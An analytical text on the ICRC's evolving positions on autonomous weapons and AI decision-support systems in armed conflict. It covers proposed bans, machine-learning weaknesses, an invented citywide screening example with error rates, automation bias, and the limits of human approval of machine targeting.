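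Autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if their use always complied with the law. In 2011 the ICRC asked whether it is morally acceptable to delegate choices about life and death to machines. In 2015 it linked this question to the Martens Clause and called it fundamental for these weapons "irrespective of their compliance with IHL".

By 2019 the ICRC had named three concerns: people would no longer decide whether to use force, moral responsibility would become too diffuse, and the victims would lose their dignity. In 2021 it explained that a person can spare somebody whom the law permits them to kill. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a profile reduces a human life to sensor data, which the ICRC called "death by algorithm".

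People using ordinary weapons also give their victims little individual consideration, which is a difficulty for the argument from dignity. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the soldiers in it. If dignity requires somebody to think about each person before killing them, much lawful warfare violates it. If it only requires somebody to decide to attack that trench, the commander of an autonomous weapon has made a similar but vaguer decision. The argument is more convincing as a matter of degree, because the less people know about whom they are about to kill, the less they can be said to have decided to kill them.

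The argument's legal force is uncertain too. In 2015 the ICRC cited a "sense of deep discomfort" in debates among states, experts and the public as evidence of public conscience. That is weak support for a binding prohibition while governments disagree so openly. In 2019 the ICRC wrote only that the principles of humanity "may demand" limits or prohibitions. The moral argument supports making a new rule more strongly than it shows that one already exists.

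### What the ICRC has asked of states

| Year | Request |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Informed discussion, and no premature use where respect for IHL cannot be guaranteed |
| 2015 | "Concrete steps" to prevent the loss of human control, and shared experience of existing weapons |
| 2019 | "Internationally agreed limits", with urgent agreement on the type and degree of human control |
| 2021 | New binding rules: two prohibitions, and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons |
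| 2025 | The same prohibitions, with mostly stricter restrictions |

In the Challenges reports, the ICRC first asked states to agree on common limits on autonomous weapons in 2019. In the 2015 report, it discussed where the limits of autonomy should lie and asked states to share the limits they were setting on their own weapons. The ICRC stated in 2021 that it had urged states to establish internationally agreed limits "since 2015". The 2015 report does not support that claim, though it may rest on other statements from that year. The 2019 request was not necessarily for a treaty, since the ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that it had until then left open whether the limits should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices.

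Since 2021 the ICRC has sought bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The first ban rests largely on existing law. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and the 2025 paper describes using a weapon whose effects nobody can predict as "tantamount to blind firing". The second ban would go further. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded seconds before the strike. It also makes the moral argument and cites the treaty against anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

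The ICRC also wants states to act before such weapons are common, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. It says that armed forces now use autonomous weapons against objects, not people, though the disputed reports from Libya suggest that this may already be changing. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) noted that the two leaders did not seek a blanket ban. On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

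The restrictions on other weapons have changed more than the bans. In 2021 the ICRC wanted limits on targets, "such as" allowing only objects that are military by nature. By the 2025 paper that example had become a requirement. A radar or a tank would qualify, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed would not. The absence of civilians also went from an example to a requirement. The ICRC became more flexible on supervision. Users must be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

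States have not accepted all of this. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) welcomed the elements the CCW group had drafted but said any treaty would need several more.

The ICRC's proposals would have barred the commander in the invented case from launching the munition over a district with a clinic in it. They would have allowed the radar as a target, and their ban on anti-personnel weapons would not have protected its crew. Existing law leaves the commander to judge whether to launch.

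## Artificial intelligence and machine learning in the 2019 report

In 2011 the ICRC thought a truly autonomous weapon would need artificial intelligence (AI), which still seemed a distant prospect. According to the ICRC's *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*, a speaker that September asked whether there would not always be someone who had switched the robot on, "even if artificial intelligence were to be achieved". The 2015 pages on autonomous weapons do not mention AI. In 2019 the ICRC gave AI its own section of just under two pages, which also covers software that does not itself fire weapons.

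### What the ICRC means by AI

In 2019, the ICRC defined AI systems as computer programs that carry out tasks, often associated with human intelligence, "that require cognition ...". Machine learning systems are AI systems that learn from data, and the data "ultimately define the way they function". To make software recognise tanks, a programmer could write rules about turrets and tracks. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of labelled pictures, and the software derives its own rules, which may be very hard to inspect.

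The ICRC distinguished AI and machine learning from "simple" algorithms, but did not say exactly how they differ. Four months earlier, its longer position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), had defined AI more loosely as the use of computers for tasks "previously requiring human intelligence, cognition or reasoning". Under that definition, a computer that calculates artillery tables would count as AI, because people once calculated them by hand. The edited version of the paper that the ICRC published in 2021 used wording close to that of the Challenges report.

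Not all autonomous weapons use AI. As the ICRC explained in the longer paper, existing air defences with autonomous modes generally run on simple, rule-based software. Many military robots use AI but are not autonomous weapons, because they use it only to steer or to monitor the ground.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Munition that finds tanks with trained image software and attacks them | Ship's gun that follows fixed rules to shoot down missiles |
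| Not an autonomous weapon | Drone that navigates with AI while a person chooses the target | Rifle |

### Military hardware and cyber operations

The ICRC described three overlapping areas in which AI matters for people caught up in war. One is the control of military hardware, especially uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. The ICRC's immediate concern here was autonomous weapons, and it singled out "automatic target recognition", software that identifies objects such as tanks in sensor data. It expected that such software could become a basis for future autonomous weapons and make them less predictable. An army can also use the same kind of software only to advise an analyst.

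Recognition software can make mistakes that a person never would, because it classifies images without understanding them. The ICRC cited researchers who tricked a program into identifying a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso. Image software has improved a great deal since then, but an enemy has a strong incentive to find new ways to fool it. In June 2026 the ICRC still considered AI particularly vulnerable where opponents deliberately try to deceive it, for instance by tampering with its data.

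In cyber and information operations, the ICRC wrote in 2019, AI could search for vulnerabilities automatically, or defend a network while launching counter-attacks, which could increase the speed and number of attacks. AI models can now search for vulnerabilities automatically. Automatic counter-attacks are risky because attackers often work through other people's computers. If they had taken over a hospital's server, the software might strike back at the hospital before anyone noticed. In the longer paper, the ICRC wrote that some of these systems might be called "digital autonomous weapons".

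AI also makes it easier to fabricate text, audio, photos and video. The ICRC feared that false information could lead to civilians being arrested, attacked or refused essential services. In its next Challenges report, in 2024, the ICRC applied to deepfakes the old rule that combatants may not kill, injure or capture an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection. A fake video that led soldiers to mistake an armed unit for a medical team and let it approach could break this rule.

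### Software that advises people

The ICRC thought the third area, decision-making, had "perhaps the most far-reaching implications". A decision-support system combines data from many sources to identify people or objects, study "patterns of life" such as where someone sleeps and whom they meet, recommend a course of action, or predict what an enemy will do. The ICRC's examples range from choosing whom to attack to setting overall military strategy.

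The subject extends beyond weapons to decisions about detention. An army that has captured several hundred men might use software to predict which of them would be dangerous if released. The ICRC compared this to the risk-assessment programs that police and courts use for arrests, bail and sentencing, where bias and inaccuracy were already debated. If the software wrongly predicts that a man is dangerous, the mistake is hard to discover, because he stays in custody and has no chance to show that he is harmless.

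In 2019 the ICRC also listed decisions on the use of nuclear weapons among the possible applications, but it did not propose a specific rule. By 2024 it held that armed forces must never build such tools into nuclear command-and-control systems.

The ICRC did not oppose decision-support systems as such. It wrote in 2019 that faster and broader analysis might help people comply with IHL and reduce the risks to civilians. But the same analysis might lead them to wrong decisions and violations of the law, and the ICRC named three weaknesses of the technology, which it explained in the longer paper:

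- *Unpredictability:* a machine learning system may respond differently to the same situation, and its developers may not know what it has learned.
- *Lack of transparency:* users often cannot find out why the system produced a particular result.
- *Bias:* a system trained on unrepresentative data may repeat or worsen existing prejudices, and good data from wars is scarce.

### An invented example: screening a million people

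Suppose an army uses software to search for 1,000 enemy fighters among the 1,000,000 people in a city. The software identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This example and its error rates are invented.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Screened | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

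Only about 8% of the flagged people are fighters. The software wrongly flags only one in a hundred non-fighters, but there are 999 times as many non-fighters as fighters. Even if engineers cut the false alarms to a tenth, more than half of the flagged people would not be fighters. If the army instead screened 10,000 people near a barracks and 1,000 of them were fighters, about 91% of the flags would be correct at the original error rates. An officer therefore needs to know whom the army screened as well as how accurate the software is.

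A flag from the citywide search could not justify an attack by itself, because IHL requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the odds are about eleven to one against a flagged person being a fighter. Someone therefore has to check all 10,890 flagged people. This takes 60.5 hours of work at 20 seconds per person, or 1,815 hours at ten minutes per person, so the army would need thirty times as many analysts to finish the longer checks in the same time.

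An analyst might confirm in 20 seconds that the name and photograph match, but finding out why the software flagged someone, and whether there is an innocent explanation, takes much longer. The ICRC addressed this problem when it wrote that armies may need to design and use these systems to inform decisions at "human speed" rather than accelerate them to "machine speed". Under this principle, software can produce a list at any speed, but armies must not attack until people have made real judgements. The ICRC did not say how long those judgements take, and even ten minutes may be too short.

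The example also shows why armies want such software. Spending ten minutes on each of the million residents would take almost 167,000 hours, and the software removes about 99% of that work. An army can use the time it saves for careful checks or for attacking more people.

### The human-centred approach

The ICRC's answer was a "human-centred" approach, in which people must keep control and judgement over tasks and decisions that may seriously affect people's lives, particularly where specific rules of IHL apply. AI should improve human decisions, not replace the people who make them. The legal basis is the same as for autonomous weapons.

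However, putting a person in charge is not enough. The ICRC warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, and of a "moral buffer", when people shift responsibility onto the machine. An analyst who has approved 500 names without a known mistake may stop looking closely at the next one. The person in charge also needs to understand the situation and have time to intervene.

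The ICRC therefore wanted systems to meet three further conditions, one for each weakness. They should be predictable and reliable, so the army would have to test whether the hypothetical software's error rates hold in another city. They should be transparent, so that an analyst could see that the software flagged a woman because she often changes her phone and address, as both fighters and refugees do. They should also be free of bias, which would be doubtful if most of the fighters in the training data came from one ethnic group. These conditions are demanding, and a complex machine learning system may be unable to meet the second one fully.

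The ICRC wanted legal reviews of new weapons to help enforce these conditions. In the published edition of the 2019 report, it said reviews should cover software that "supports decision-making processes for use of that weapon system". This clearly includes a program that calculates where a particular missile should strike, but less clearly a general database of suspects, which an army might use with any weapon, and for arrests as well as attacks.

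### When a person approves the machine's choice

The ICRC wrote in the longer paper that a system that starts an attack by itself is effectively an autonomous weapon, whereas one that only gives advice is not. In a later explanation, the ICRC confirmed that a decision-support system may feed information to a weapon without making it autonomous, as long as a human makes the decision.

This boundary is easy to apply when an officer studies a recommendation, looks at other intelligence and orders a strike. But if software sends targets to an armed drone, which attacks unless an officer objects within ten seconds, the drone is an autonomous weapon because nobody has to approve the attack. If the officer instead has to press a button to approve each target, and does so within two seconds every time, the system counts as decision support, although it might strike the same people.

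A government could try to avoid rules on autonomous weapons by adding a button that an officer must press before a drone strikes. The officer can refuse the strike and, unlike the user of an autonomous weapon, knows what the target is and when it will be hit. The button also makes it easier to say who was responsible. But it protects civilians only if the officer has the time, information and authority to refuse. In 2024 the ICRC warned that someone who relies on a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful becomes "a human rubber stamp".

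### Decision-support systems in recent wars

Armed forces now use these systems in war. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), which reviews developments up to September 2024, found that reports from war zones showed AI increasingly becoming part of decisions on the use of force. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, also observed growing use in armed conflict during 2024, and warned in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024) that the systems might threaten peace and stability. It is much harder to establish how often officers reject a recommendation, or whether the systems have reduced or increased civilian deaths overall.

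The ICRC's 2024 Challenges report described how several systems might work together. One identifies possible targets in drone footage, another recommends a weapon, and a third predicts how the enemy will react. An error in the first can spread through the rest. If each of the three systems were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time.

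The ICRC thought AI was better suited to tasks with clear goals, a limited number of outcomes and good data, such as planning transport or choosing between available weapons. It thought AI was ill-suited to working out why a civilian is carrying something to a front-line position, or what an enemy intends to do with a building. AI has become much better at interpreting context since 2024, so this judgement may be partly out of date. But armies still have few reliable records of people's intentions in war to test AI on, and their enemies still try to mislead them.

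There is a serious case that these tools can protect civilians. *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (Harper, 2024) describes the argument that people make errors and rely on mental shortcuts, so AI could make targeting more precise and more lawful. The counter-argument is that AI may decide as badly as people or worse, and that its mistakes carry disproportionate risks.

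In 2024, the ICRC accepted much of the optimistic case. Software could help planners choose the weapon and method of attack that would harm the fewest civilians, track where civilians are, or recognise the emblem on a hospital. Some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. But the ICRC noted that armies are collecting more and more data to identify targets, and that it is unclear whether they are investing as much in data on what they must not attack. A system trained mostly on tanks and rocket launchers may not recognise an ambulance. If an army's targeting policy is unlawful, a better tool would only help the army carry it out faster and on a larger scale.

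The ICRC advised checking each output against all other available intelligence, since a single system is unlikely to be enough, especially when planners have time. It also recommended deliberately slowing parts of the process. Commanders already practise "tactical patience", waiting to see how a situation develops before they act. This advice conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying the software, which is to decide faster than the enemy, so an army that fears being slower may not follow it.

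The ICRC has kept to this position since. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it wrote that armed forces must design and use such tools only to support human decisions, not to "hinder or replace" them. In 2026 it again warned that AI could increase the pace and scale of war and reduce human control.

Yet the ICRC's 2026 position paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, even though the ICRC lists the use of AI in targeting among the trends that could erode existing legal limits. A practical reason for excluding them is that a treaty covering everything from transport planning to target lists would be even harder to agree on. But the ICRC's proposed treaty would not apply to the software in the invented example as long as a person approved each attack, however briefly. The army would still have to obey the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
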